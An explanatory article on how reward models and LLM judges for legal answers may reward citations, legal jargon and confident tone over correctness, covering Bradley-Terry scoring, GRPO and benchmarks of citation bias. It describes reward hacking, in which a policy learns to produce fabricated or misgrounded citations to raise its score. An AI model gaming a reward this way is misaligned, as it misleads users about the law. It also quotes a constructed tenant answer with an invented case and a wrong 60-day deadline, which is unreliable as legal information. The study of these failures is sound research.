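# Reward models for legal answers: when a preference for citations and formal tone departs from legal correctness

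## What is a reward model, and what makes a legal answer correct?

A reward model scores an answer, or picks the better of two, in place of a human judge while a language model is being trained. The language model, called the policy, writes answers. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this method arose for problems where the goal is hard to specify but people can still state a preference.

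Law doesn't fit that description well. Whether a landlord has missed a deadline has a correct answer, but the person comparing two responses often has no way of knowing which one is right. They can see surface features, which anyone can notice without knowing the law, such as the number of citations, the legal vocabulary and the length. Each can serve as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality people want. If a reward model's score follows these features more closely than it follows the law, training will push the policy towards answers that look like a lawyer's work but may be wrong.

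### A tenant's question

The example below is constructed. The statute in it is real; the tenant, both answers and the court case are inventions. A tenant writes that she moved out of her apartment in Sacramento five weeks ago, that the landlord has kept her deposit of 1,800 dollars and sent her nothing, and asks whether she can get it back. Here is a plain answer:

> Very likely, yes. Under California Civil Code section 1950.5, your landlord had 21 days after you moved out to return the deposit or send you an itemized list of deductions and whatever was left. Five weeks is too late. You can ask in writing for the full amount and, if that doesn't work, sue in small claims court. There, the landlord has to show that any deductions are reasonable, and a judge who finds bad faith can award you up to twice the deposit in addition to the deposit itself. The landlord may still have a claim against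 you for any damage you caused to the apartment.

And here is one with more citations:

> Pursuant to Cal. Civ. Code § 1950.5(g), a lessor may retain a security deposit for sixty (60) calendar days following surrender of the premises. See *Orrin v. Calder Street Apartments* (Cal. Ct. App. 2014) (sixty-day period mandatory). Your demand is therefore premature as a matter of law. Under the maxim *actori incumbit onus probandi*, the tenant moreover bears the burden of proving each deduction unreasonable. *Orrin*, supra; Cal. Civ. Code § 1950.5. No cause of action presently exists.

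The plain answer is correct. The Sacramento County Public Law Library's *Security Deposits* page gives the same 21 days, and the California Courts' *Guide to security deposits in California* confirms the extra damages for bad faith. With those damages, the tenant could ask for up to $5,400, well below the $12,500 small claims limit given in the guide.

The sixty days in the other answer are wrong, but a tenant who checked the statute would find that number in it. In a copy published by the Santa Clara County Superior Court, subdivision (g) contains the words "60 calendar days", which limit how long before the end of a fixed-term lease a landlord may send the itemised statement.

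### From preference pairs to a score

To train a reward model, developers show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. Each judgment becomes a preference pair, which consists of the question, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, warns that these judgments are not ground truth, because annotators work under time pressure and may reward confidence even in a wrong answer. An annotator who has not read section 1950.5 could easily pick a wrong answer with four citations over a correct answer with one. The dataset would then record the wrong answer as chosen, without the annotator's reason, because a plain preference pair has no field for it.

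A formula known as the Bradley-Terry model turns these choices into scores. It assumes that each answer has a score *r*, and that the chance of people preferring answer *i* to answer *j* depends on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

If the reward model gives the cited tenant answer 1.3 and the plain one 0.5, the gap is 0.8. Since 1/(1 + e^−0.8) is about 0.69, the model predicts that people will choose the cited answer 69% of the time. A gap of zero predicts an even split, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. Scores of 101.3 and 100.5 would also give 69%, because only the difference matters. A score therefore has no meaning by itself, and it is not the probability that the answer is correct.

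The scores themselves usually come from a language model with a small extra layer on top, which converts the model's internal representation of the question and answer into a single number. Training adjusts the weights so as to lower a loss on each pair:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}\right)$$

where σ is the function on the right of the first formula. With the tenant scores above, the loss is 0.37 for an annotator who chose the cited answer and 1.17 for one who chose the plain answer. If 69 of every 100 annotators choose the cited answer, the average loss is lowest at a gap of exactly 0.8. The reward model ends up reproducing how often people preferred an answer, whatever made them prefer it.

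### Three kinds of reward in law

The model just described is a scalar reward model, which takes in text and outputs one number. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of these models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on RewardHackBench, a set of answer pairs that differ by one deliberate flaw. In all eight, the last step is a weighted sum over the internal representation of the text, which doesn't involve looking up statutes. If the representation carries a signal for "contains case citations", and that signal correlated with annotators' choices, it can add to the score whether or not the cases exist.

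A language model can also act as the judge. The developer gives it instructions, the question and the two answers, and asks for a verdict, usually with reasons. Lambert reports that such judges tend to do worse than dedicated reward models on general benchmarks. In law, they seem to do better. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks, with human annotators verifying which answer was better. The best prompted judge, Claude Opus 4.7, picked the better answer in 86.85% of pairs, and the best scalar model did so in 78.14%. The benchmark presents each pair to the judges twice, with the order swapped, because a judge may favour whichever answer comes first.

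An LLM judge can be given material that a bare comparison leaves out, such as a reference answer (an authoritative answer to compare the candidates with) or a rubric (a list of criteria). This helps, but it doesn't stop the judge from overvaluing legal form. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o was given the correct analysis of a Polish procurement-law exam and still gave the papers higher marks than the examining committee did, largely because it overrated their use of legal provisions.

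The third option is a hand-written formula, a short program that computes the reward from properties of the text. To see how such a formula would affect a model, Sahoo and Shenk wrote one that adds up citations, legal terms and words (*Better Call Reward*, 2026). This kind of formula takes little compute, and anyone who reads it knows what it measures. Real systems mix these options. *Unilaw-R1* (2025) combines rules that check the final answer and its format with a language model that judges legal validity. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes using a formal verifier, software that checks legal rules written as code, as the source of the reward.

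### How a score steers the policy

The simplest use of a score is best-of-*n* sampling. The policy writes *n* answers to the same question, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. The policy itself doesn't change. How much this helps depends on which model chooses the answer. Huang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3-4B, write four answers to each question in samples from two Chinese legal benchmarks. It averaged 51.02 points without selection, 54.29 when Claude Opus 4.5 chose the answer, and 50.94 when the weakest of ten reward models did, which was no better than taking the first answer. The samples held only 50 questions per benchmark, so the small differences in the middle of the ranking are hard to trust.

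Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the policy's weights. Much current work in law uses Group Relative Policy Optimisation, or GRPO. It too begins with a group of answers to one question. The algorithm then compares each answer's score with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here *G* is the size of the group and *A* is the advantage. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and a clipping rule limits how far a single update can go. Suppose the policy answers the tenant four times. Three answers are plain and correct and score 0.5 each, while the fourth is in the cited style, is wrong, and scores 1.3. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.35. The cited answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each plain answer gets −0.58, so the update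 makes the three correct answers less likely and the wrong one more likely.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the four advantages exactly the same whether the gap is 0.8 or 0.08. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that when all the answers in a group get the same score, the advantages are zero, so the policy learns nothing from that group, however many of the answers were wrong.

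Left alone, a policy under this pressure can drift a long way from the model it started as, sometimes into nonsense. Developers therefore subtract a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen copy of the starting model:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

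The penalty averages, over the answers *y* that the policy π writes to a question *x*, the log of how much more probable each answer has become than it was under the starting model π_ref. An answer that is now ten times as probable contributes log 10, or 2.3. Sahoo and Shenk trained with groups of eight answers and a penalty weight of 0.02, which reduces 2.3 to about 0.05, a small amount compared with an advantage of 1.73. The penalty also does not depend on whether an answer is legally correct. It discourages text that the starting model would rarely have written, so a starting model that already produces confident legal prose with case names needs to change only a little to produce more of it.

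### The parts of a correct legal answer

A legally correct answer states the applicable law in force in the right jurisdiction, applies it soundly to the facts, and cites authority that supports what it claims. An answer can fail any one of these requirements while meeting the others, as Liu and colleagues showed with the legal part of RewardHackBench. Two attorneys admitted in New York drafted or revised the sound answers, and a language model rewrote each one to contain a single flaw. In one group, the rewrite shifts the burden of proof to the other party but keeps the legal standard, the citations and the outcome. In another, it drops one element of a legal test but keeps the name of the doctrine and the conclusion. In a third, it removes only qualifiers such as "likely" and "generally". Each sound answer and its rewrite form a matched pair, which means they are as alike as possible except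 in one property. The two tenant answers are not a matched pair because they differ in half a dozen ways.

Other researchers have made similar distinctions. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, label faithfulness to the retrieved documents separately from correctness, because an answer can stick to its documents and still reach the wrong legal conclusion. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) checks whether an answer raises each issue in a case and whether it decides that issue correctly. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) splits an answer into small units of information, checks each for correctness and relevance, and then looks for omissions.

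The table below applies these parts to the tenant's case. The last column is an estimate for a reader who has the answer and an internet connection but no legal training.

| Part | How an answer to the tenant could fail | Could a lay reader check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Right rule | 60 days instead of 21 | Yes, against an official guide |
| In force | An old limit on the size of deposits | Only with a dated source |
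| Right jurisdiction | Another state's deadline | Partly; the state's name is visible, an unlabelled foreign rule is not |
| All elements of the test | No mention that the landlord may send an itemised list and the balance | Rarely; nothing in the text marks the gap |
| Burden of proof | The tenant must disprove the deductions | Rarely |
| Application to the facts | Five weeks counts as "premature" | Yes, once the 21 days are known |
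| Real, supporting authority | An invented case; a real section that says something else | Existence often, support sometimes |
| Fitting confidence | "No cause of action presently exists" | The tone is visible, but not whether the law warrants it |

A rule can be real and Californian but out of date. According to a landlords' guide from the company Tellus, deposits collected since 1 July 2024 may not exceed one month's rent, or two months' for some small landlords. An answer that gave the older, higher limit would still cite the correct code and section, and many old web pages would agree with it. Errors about jurisdiction can be just as hard to notice. RewardHackBench includes a tenant's question about mould and broken heating that doesn't specify a state, and the flawed answer cites a Pennsylvania decision and a California statute within a few lines of each other.

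The first step in checking a citation is to confirm that the source exists, which is often easy. A search for a fabricated citation, one to a case or statute that does not exist, should find nothing. But legal databases have gaps. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) checked 16,263 legal citations from language models against the case-law database CourtListener and could neither confirm nor rule out 9.37% of them, compared with 0.10% of academic citations and 0.15% of medical ones. *Orrin v. Calder Street Apartments* might be a real case missing from the database. The second, harder step is to check for misgrounded citations, which lead to a real source that does not support the statement they are attached to. Both references to section 1950.5 in the wrong answer are misgrounded. Confirming that the statute exists would not reveal the error, so the tenant has to read the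 subdivision and work out which event the sixty days refer to.

Lay readers judge legal answers much better when they have the right material. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two authors rated a model's answers to questions about statutes, with the official answer and the relevant legal documents beside each one. They agreed closely (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), and they considered specialist legal knowledge unnecessary for the task. But their task was to compare an answer with a known solution. The tenant has no such solution, and neither does an annotator who sees only two answers, so both have to judge by what is on the page, which is mostly surface features.

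Goodhart's law, as Lambert quotes it, holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For legal answers, this would mean that citations may be a fair sign of careful work but become a poor one once training rewards them, because the policy can learn to supply citations without doing the work. Rewarding only genuine citations does not solve this problem. In an experiment in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026), GRPO training with a reward for authentic statutes, alongside the main task rewards, raised the authenticity score from 0.542 to 0.934, while the legal task score rose only from 0.667 to 0.669.

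## When are citations and formal tone part of a good legal answer?

One could object that a reward model that favours citations has learned something true about law. Lawyers argue by pointing to statutes and earlier decisions, and courts expect them to. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, mention a federal court in Ohio that warned an attorney it would disregard case citations without exact page references.

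People who grade legal AI also give citations a lot of weight. In Vals AI's *VLAIR*, a test of four AI products on 200 US legal research questions, accuracy counted for 50% of the score, "authoritativeness" (reliable and relevant sources) for 40%, and structure and readability for 10%, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's latest benchmark finds legal and general AI now outperform lawyers* (2025). If graders scored each criterion all or nothing, a correct, readable answer with no sources would get 60 points out of 100, and a wrong but readable one with good sources would get 50.

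The objection applies to vocabulary too. The plain answer to the tenant uses the term "bad faith" because a judge has to find bad faith before awarding extra damages. "If the landlord was unfair" would be easier to read but would describe a different test.

The graders at Vals AI assessed the quality of an answer's sources, not just whether it had any. A feature is part of quality if an expert who has already checked everything else in the answer would still rate the answer higher for having it. A feature is only a signal of quality if it tends to appear in good answers but would not raise that expert's rating. A citation is therefore part of quality when it supports its claim, but the mere presence of a citation is only a signal.

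Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, define the support a citation gives as a relation between a claim, an authority and a legal context, which includes the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the case. The relation holds only if the source exists, supports the claim, applies in that context, is current and has the legal status that the answer gives it. Very little of this is visible in the answer. A reward model built on a large language model may have learned what a famous case decided, but for an obscure one it has to rely mostly on how the citation looks.

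### How a citation can fail

Several of the examples below come from Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, who tested commercial legal research tools.

| Failure | Example | What it takes to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | *Orrin v. Calder Street Apartments*, in the constructed tenant answer | A database lookup, and a wider search if that finds nothing |
| Misgrounded | A Westlaw tool cited *Robers v. U.S.* for the opposite of what the Supreme Court held | Reading the source |
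| Overruled | Lexis+ AI applied the abortion standard from *Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022 | Checking the later history of the case |
| Wrong jurisdiction | Another state's real deadline for returning deposits | Comparing the source with the place of the dispute |
| Real but irrelevant | A real 30-day deadline for appeals, given to someone who has 60 days | Comparing the conditions of the rule with the facts |

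Looking up a citation takes the least effort of any check, but it can pass a false citation or fail to find a correct one. The volume and page number in "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348" belong to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*, so the checker has to compare the name as well. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's test set included 132 correct citations for which a CourtListener lookup returned nothing. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated. GPT-5 flagged 25.0% and confirmed many of the others by searching elsewhere.

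Human error also makes invented citations harder to identify. In *A Typology of Typos*, Sobel, Liu and Park (2026) examined millions of court filings from 2015 to 2025 and found that roughly 6% of citations were defective, including in the years before generative AI. They note that a citation with a technical slip can still lead a reader to the right case. A reward that treats every citation that fails a lookup as invented would penalize those slips too.

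Misgrounded citations take more work to detect. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson planted errors in short passages, most of them from real appellate briefs, and had a GPT-5 agent look for the errors using case-law and web searches. The agent found 83.2% of the misrepresented holdings but only 52.8% of the wrong page references, partly because free copies of opinions often lack the official page numbers. It also raised many false alarms, with only 40.8% of the segments it flagged, across all types of error, matching a planted error.

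To find out whether a case is still good law, a checker needs a record of how later courts treated it, which CourtListener doesn't provide. Even with such a record, someone who checked only the linked case would have missed the *Casey* error. Lexis+ AI linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which no court had overturned. But *Reynolds* describes *Casey*, and the tool presented that description as current law.

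The appeal deadline in the last row is an example from Taranukhin and Shwartz. A user has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. An answer that says yes can cite Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A), a real rule on the right topic that does set a 30-day limit. But the next subparagraph allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A user who believed the answer might give up after 30 days, while they could still appeal.

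### Terms of art, padding and hedges

Formal wording needs the same kind of sorting, and a quick first test is to paraphrase it in everyday English. A phrase is a term of art if the paraphrase changes its legal meaning, and padding if it doesn't. In the wrong answer to the tenant, "pursuant to" could become "under" and "sixty (60) calendar days" could be "60 days" without changing the meaning. The Latin maxim means that the claimant generally bears the burden of proof, which doesn't help with deposit deductions because the landlord has to justify them.

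A precise term can also make a mistake worse. One Westlaw answer in the study by Magesh and colleagues claimed that a paragraph in a federal bankruptcy rule describes certain filing deadlines as "jurisdictional". A lay reader may take this as a formal word for "strict", but to a lawyer it means that the court has no power to excuse a late filing, even if the other side never objects. The rule contains no such paragraph, and a Supreme Court decision on a related provision points the other way. In another answer, Lexis+ AI gave the "equity clean-up doctrine" the definition of the clean hands doctrine, which bars people who have themselves acted in bad faith from certain remedies. The clean-up doctrine is about whether a court hearing an equitable claim may also decide the legal claims that come with it. Both names are real legal terms, so a reward for legal vocabulary would credit either one.

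A legal answer can hedge too little or too much. The rewrites in RewardHackBench that remove "likely" and "generally" make an answer more certain than the law allows. To examine excessive hedging as well, Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote six difficult legal questions and three answers to each. One answer stated the default rule flatly, another refused or gave a general disclaimer, and a third said only as much as the authority supported and named the condition on which it depended. The refusals avoided unsupported claims but also withheld procedural information that the user needed. Because the researchers wrote all 18 answers, the exercise doesn't measure how often models make either mistake. It does suggest that a useful hedge mentions a fact that would change the answer, as in "If a federal agency is a party, you have 60 days." "Laws vary, so consult an attorney" mentions no such fact and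 could go at the end of almost any answer.

### A two-way test

To find out whether a reward model values a feature for the right reason, hold correctness fixed and vary the feature, then hold the feature fixed and vary correctness. Since legal correctness, as defined earlier, includes supporting authority, the test has to separate the legal content (the rule and its application to the facts) from the citations. A simple model of the score is

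$$r = a \cdot L + b \cdot C$$

where *L* is 1 if the legal content is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *C* is 1 if the answer has a citation and 0 if it has none. Varying the citation alone measures *b*, and varying the legal content alone measures *a*. Real reward models need not add things up so neatly, but the formula shows what can go wrong. If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.8, a wrong answer with a citation scores 0.8 and a correct one without scores 0.5.

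A supporting citation improves an answer, so a positive *b* is not a fault in itself. The comparison therefore needs three versions of the same correct answer: one without a citation, one with a citation that supports the claim, and one with a citation that doesn't. Only the supporting citation should raise the score. If the unsupportive citation raises it just as much, the reward model is responding to the presence of a citation.

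A correct answer without citations should score above an answer that gets the law wrong, but below the same answer with a supporting citation. For example, an answer might state that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage without citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established the right. Magesh and colleagues would code this answer as "incomplete", because it contains nothing false but leaves out the authority that a researcher needs.

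If the same correct statement cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning, Magesh and colleagues would count it as a hallucination, and so as a worse failure than having no citation. A reward model that counts citations would instead prefer the answer with the false citation. Magesh and colleagues' ranking seems right for a reward model, because a citation is itself a claim about what a source contains, and a reader who copies a false one into a letter or a brief suffers the consequences. The error doesn't harm every reader, though. A tenant who is correctly told about the 21 days and never looks up the citation loses nothing. Even in court, the lawyer Damien Charlotin told AFP for *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), some lawyers with hallucinated citations still win because they were right on the merits, although their credibility is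 "in tatters".

The appeal deadline makes a particularly clean test because an answer's correctness can change while its wording, citation and tone stay the same. "You have 30 days under Rule 4(a)(1)(A)" is right for someone who lost to a private company but wrong for someone who lost to the Department of Veterans Affairs. A reward model that gives the answer the same score in both cases fails to penalize the error.

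The test is hard to apply to an argument for changing the law. Taranukhin and Shwartz accept such an argument as warranted, even if a court would reject it, provided that the answer states the current law accurately, labels the proposed change as an argument and discloses the authority against it. Without the label, the answer misstates the current law, so this hedge cannot vary while correctness stays fixed. Someone who treated all cautious wording as a matter of style would misread the result.

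### Real tools and real courts

Legal research tools from the two dominant US providers can give answers that have good-looking citations but get the law wrong. In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested three of these tools on 202 preregistered questions, which covered general research, matters that depend on time or jurisdiction, false premises and simple facts about cases. All three tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a document collection and gives the language model the results along with the question. The researchers scored the answers by hand. A second labeller independently scored a sample of 48 and agreed with the original labels in 85.4% of cases (a kappa of 0.77).

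| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length in words, without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | Over 1 in 6 | 219 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | 1 in 3 | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | Over 1 in 6 | 175 |

"Accurate" means correct and properly supported, and "hallucinated" means wrong or misgrounded. Westlaw's answers were the longest and the most error-prone, and the researchers note that longer answers have more opportunities for error. One Westlaw answer included the false claim that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a matter of federal law, which no state court can do.

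The study behind these figures predates Lexis's Protégé and Westlaw's CoCounsel, both released in 2025, as LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out. The Vals AI test doesn't provide newer figures for either company, because LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, Westlaw's owner, did not take part, according to *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. The problem seems to persist. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said both companies' AI often cited cases that "do not stand for the principles" claimed. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions a federal case from October 2026 in which the person who wrote the filings admitted relying on unchecked statements of law from one of Westlaw's AI tools.

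*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) evaluated eight research-built systems on the EU's data protection regulation and on Luxembourg civil law. The share of answers with at least one unsupported or contradicted claim ranged from 8.3% to 48.3%. This rate depends heavily on whether unsupported claims are counted. One system built on GPT-5 had an unsupported or contradicted claim in 36.2% of its answers about the regulation, but a contradicted claim in only 5.3%.

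Liu, Stammbach and Henderson asked eight generations of ChatGPT models, none with access to a legal database, to draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts. They counted a citation as hallucinated only if the case didn't exist or the name didn't match. The hallucination rate fell from around 25% for early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release in 2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and the cases were less famous, which makes them harder to check.

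Some hallucinated citations reach judges. Charlotin keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported on 23 November that it had 2,334 cases. The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 and then 376, which Charlotin attributes largely to better models. The database covers only what courts noticed and wrote about, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate. In a much larger sample of filings, Sobel, Liu and Park found no spike in invalid case citations after generative AI arrived, though they stress how hard it is to tell hallucinations from human mistakes at scale.

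The best-known decision is *Mata v. Avianca*, from a federal court in New York in June 2023. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, two attorneys opposing a motion to dismiss an injury claim cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court and the opposing side questioned these decisions, the attorneys submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the attorneys and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

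In a more recent Delaware dispute, *Leiske v. Kidd*, lawyers cited cases with invented quotations. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that, after the other side complained, the lawyers admitted they had revised the brief with AI and had not verified the citations. They filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

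## Do human and model judges reward citations that support nothing?

In *Leiske v. Kidd*, the other side had a strong reason to read the cited cases. A person who compares two answers for a preference dataset has much less reason to read the sources and may vote without opening any. Two large studies of how such votes relate to citation quality found conflicting results. Neither is about law, and nobody seems to have run the same analysis on legal answers.

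### Two platforms, two results

On the website Search Arena, members of the public put questions to language models that can search the web. Each user sees answers from two unnamed models side by side and can vote for one. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected 12,652 votes in seven weeks. For about 800 conversations, they had a language model split the answers into claims and judge whether the web page cited for each claim supported it, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it.

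They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model, the formula that turns choices into scores, with extra terms for the citations. In simplified form:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(s_A - s_B + \beta_S \Delta_S + \beta_I \Delta_I + \beta_C \Delta_C\right)$$

*s* is the overall strength of the model that wrote the answer. Each Δ is the difference between the two answers in the number of supporting (*S*), irrelevant (*I*) or contradicting (*C*) citations, on a normalised scale. The coefficient β measures how strongly that difference is associated with the votes.

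The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. If two equally strong models write answers that differ only by one unit in supporting citations, the formula predicts that about 57% of users will choose the answer with more of them (σ(0.29) ≈ 0.57). The prediction for irrelevant citations is also about 57%. The coefficient for contradicting citations did not differ significantly from zero. Users may have ignored contradictions, or 800 conversations may have contained too few of them to measure an effect.

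Miroyan and colleagues stress that these numbers don't show what caused the votes. Answers with many cited claims can differ from others in many ways, including length, and users also tended to prefer longer answers. In some of the irrelevant citations, the page was loosely related to the claim, or the model had drawn an inference that went slightly beyond the source. A user could open such a page, skim it and still miss the problem.

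*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a similar platform for questions about scientific literature. Its initial raters were 102 researchers who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and took an hour of training before voting. The table compares the coefficients.

| Feature of the answer | Miroyan and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
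| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (one category with contradicting) |
| Contradicting citations | Not significant | −0.154 (one category with irrelevant) |
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

The researchers favoured answers whose citations supported the claims and tended to reject those whose citations didn't. Careless voting by the public can't fully explain the contrast, because random votes would push every coefficient towards zero rather than make irrelevant citations look attractive. Agreement was lower for the public's votes, though. Three experts who reviewed a sample of Search Arena votes agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties, while second raters in SciArena agreed with the first in 82% of cases.

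The conflict may still be smaller than it looks, because the SciArena analysis puts irrelevant and contradicting citations in one category. If researchers ignored the irrelevant ones and strongly disliked the contradicting ones, the category's coefficient could also be negative.

### Expertise, access or something else?

One plausible explanation is that researchers know their field and can read the papers, but the two platforms also differ in other ways. SciArena gave both models the same 30 passages from scientific papers and removed bold text, bullet points and similar formatting from their answers. In Search Arena, people could ask about anything, and the competing systems ran their own searches. Access to sources is also a weak explanation by itself, because Search Arena users could have looked up the web pages cited in the answers.

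Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, went back to 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons and gave the same pairs to four model judges. They used mixed-effects models, a kind of regression that allows for differences between groups, such as the subject of the question or the models that wrote the answers. Unlike the earlier analysis, theirs separates the number of citations from their diversity, which they define as

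$$C_D = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where *p_i* is the share of the answer's citations that go to source *i*. The wrong answer to the tenant has four citations, two to the statute and two to the invented case, which gives a diversity of 1. Four citations to four different sources would give 2. Citing each of those four sources twice would double the count to eight and leave the diversity at 2.

The next table shows how the chance of choosing an answer changes, in percentage points, when its lead over the other answer on a feature grows by one standard deviation.

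| Feature | Human raters | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 30B | Skywork-Critic 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More diverse citations | +1.8 | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
| More citations | −3.5 | −2.1 | Not significant | Not significant | −12.8 |

The human figure for the number of citations seems to contradict the small positive coefficient that Zhao and colleagues found on the same platform, probably because the two analyses hold different things fixed. When diversity, length and content stay the same, an answer with more citations mostly repeats sources it has already cited, which researchers understandably find tiresome. Whether people prefer more citations therefore depends on what else changes with the count.

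All four model judges favoured diversity more strongly than the researchers did, but they differed sharply on the number of citations. Skywork-Critic, the only one of the four trained as a reward model, penalised extra citations by far the most. A developer who swapped one of these judges for another would get noticeably different preferences from the same answers.

The human raters could open the sources and the model judges could not, which might explain some of the gap between them, but it doesn't explain all of it. Hou and colleagues repeated the analysis on 169 comparisons from another scientific dataset, ResearchQA, in which some answers had a numbered citation with no matching entry in the reference list, or a listed reference that was never cited. These mismatches are visible without opening a source. Human raters were 10.1 points less likely to choose an answer for each standard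 deviation increase in mismatches, while none of the model judges showed a significant penalty.

The same researchers also altered the reference lists without changing the answers. When they inserted wrong years or scrambled the words of the titles, the judges' preference for the answer with altered references fell by between 5.9 and 20.1 points. When they swapped the web addresses so that titles led to the wrong pages, it fell by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the change was significant for just two judges. This is what one would expect from judges that see how a reference looks but can't follow its link. More surprisingly, random wrong years from the past lowered the preference more than years in the future did, although a judge that was checking dates should have reacted most to a paper that couldn't exist yet.

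To separate the effect of expertise from the effect of access to sources, researchers would have to give experts and lay people the same answers and show the sources to only half of each group. None of these studies did that. *Beyond Case Law* doesn't resolve the question for law either, because its raters had the official answers, not just links to the sources.

### Fake authority and model judges

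The studies so far look for patterns in answers as models wrote them, whereas *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests answers with false authority added on purpose. Three model judges each saw 500 pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, to general-knowledge questions. A language model had rewritten the wrong answers to include invented studies, the names of institutions and scholarly jargon, while the right answers had no such additions. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer in 78.8% of pairs, gpt-oss-120b in 71.2%, and Gemma 4 26B in 51.0%, which is about chance.

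Another test in the same paper varied how confident the answers sounded. The wrong answers used phrases such as "It is definitively established that", and the right ones sounded hesitant. The three judges chose correctly in 99.0%, 92.4% and 92.8% of pairs, so an assertive tone misled them much less than fake scholarship did. Both tests draw on the same collection of questions, so question difficulty probably doesn't explain the difference. However, the fake scholarship combined citations with technical vocabulary, so the results don't show which of the two misled the judges, and they don't cover law.

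*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) presents AuthorityBench, a set of 220,564 prompts that includes legal claims. Each prompt pairs a true or false claim with a real or fabricated citation, and the set covers all four combinations. The researchers also presented the claims without citations, as a baseline. They measured how often seven language models gave a factually wrong response, using another model to label the responses.

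Attaching a fabricated citation to a true claim made all seven models more likely to get the claim wrong, raising their error rates by 3.2 to 22.3 percentage points. When the claim was false, fabricated citations reduced errors in Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini, perhaps because they prompted closer scrutiny, but increased errors in two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini. The prestige of the cited journal made no consistent difference.

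A fake source seems to make some models more likely to accept a claim and others less likely, which doesn't fit the simple theory that models accept whatever has a citation. Models in the second group may reject a true claim along with the fake source. A judge model of this kind could mark down a correct legal answer because of one bad citation, where a lawyer would correct the citation and keep the answer.

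Legal claims were the least affected in every model, and the change often wasn't statistically significant. Khurana and colleagues suggest this is because legal language is distinctive and the error rates for legal claims were already low. DeepSeek V3.2 erred in 6.99% of cases when legal claims came with legal citations, compared with 35.69% when the citations came from other fields.

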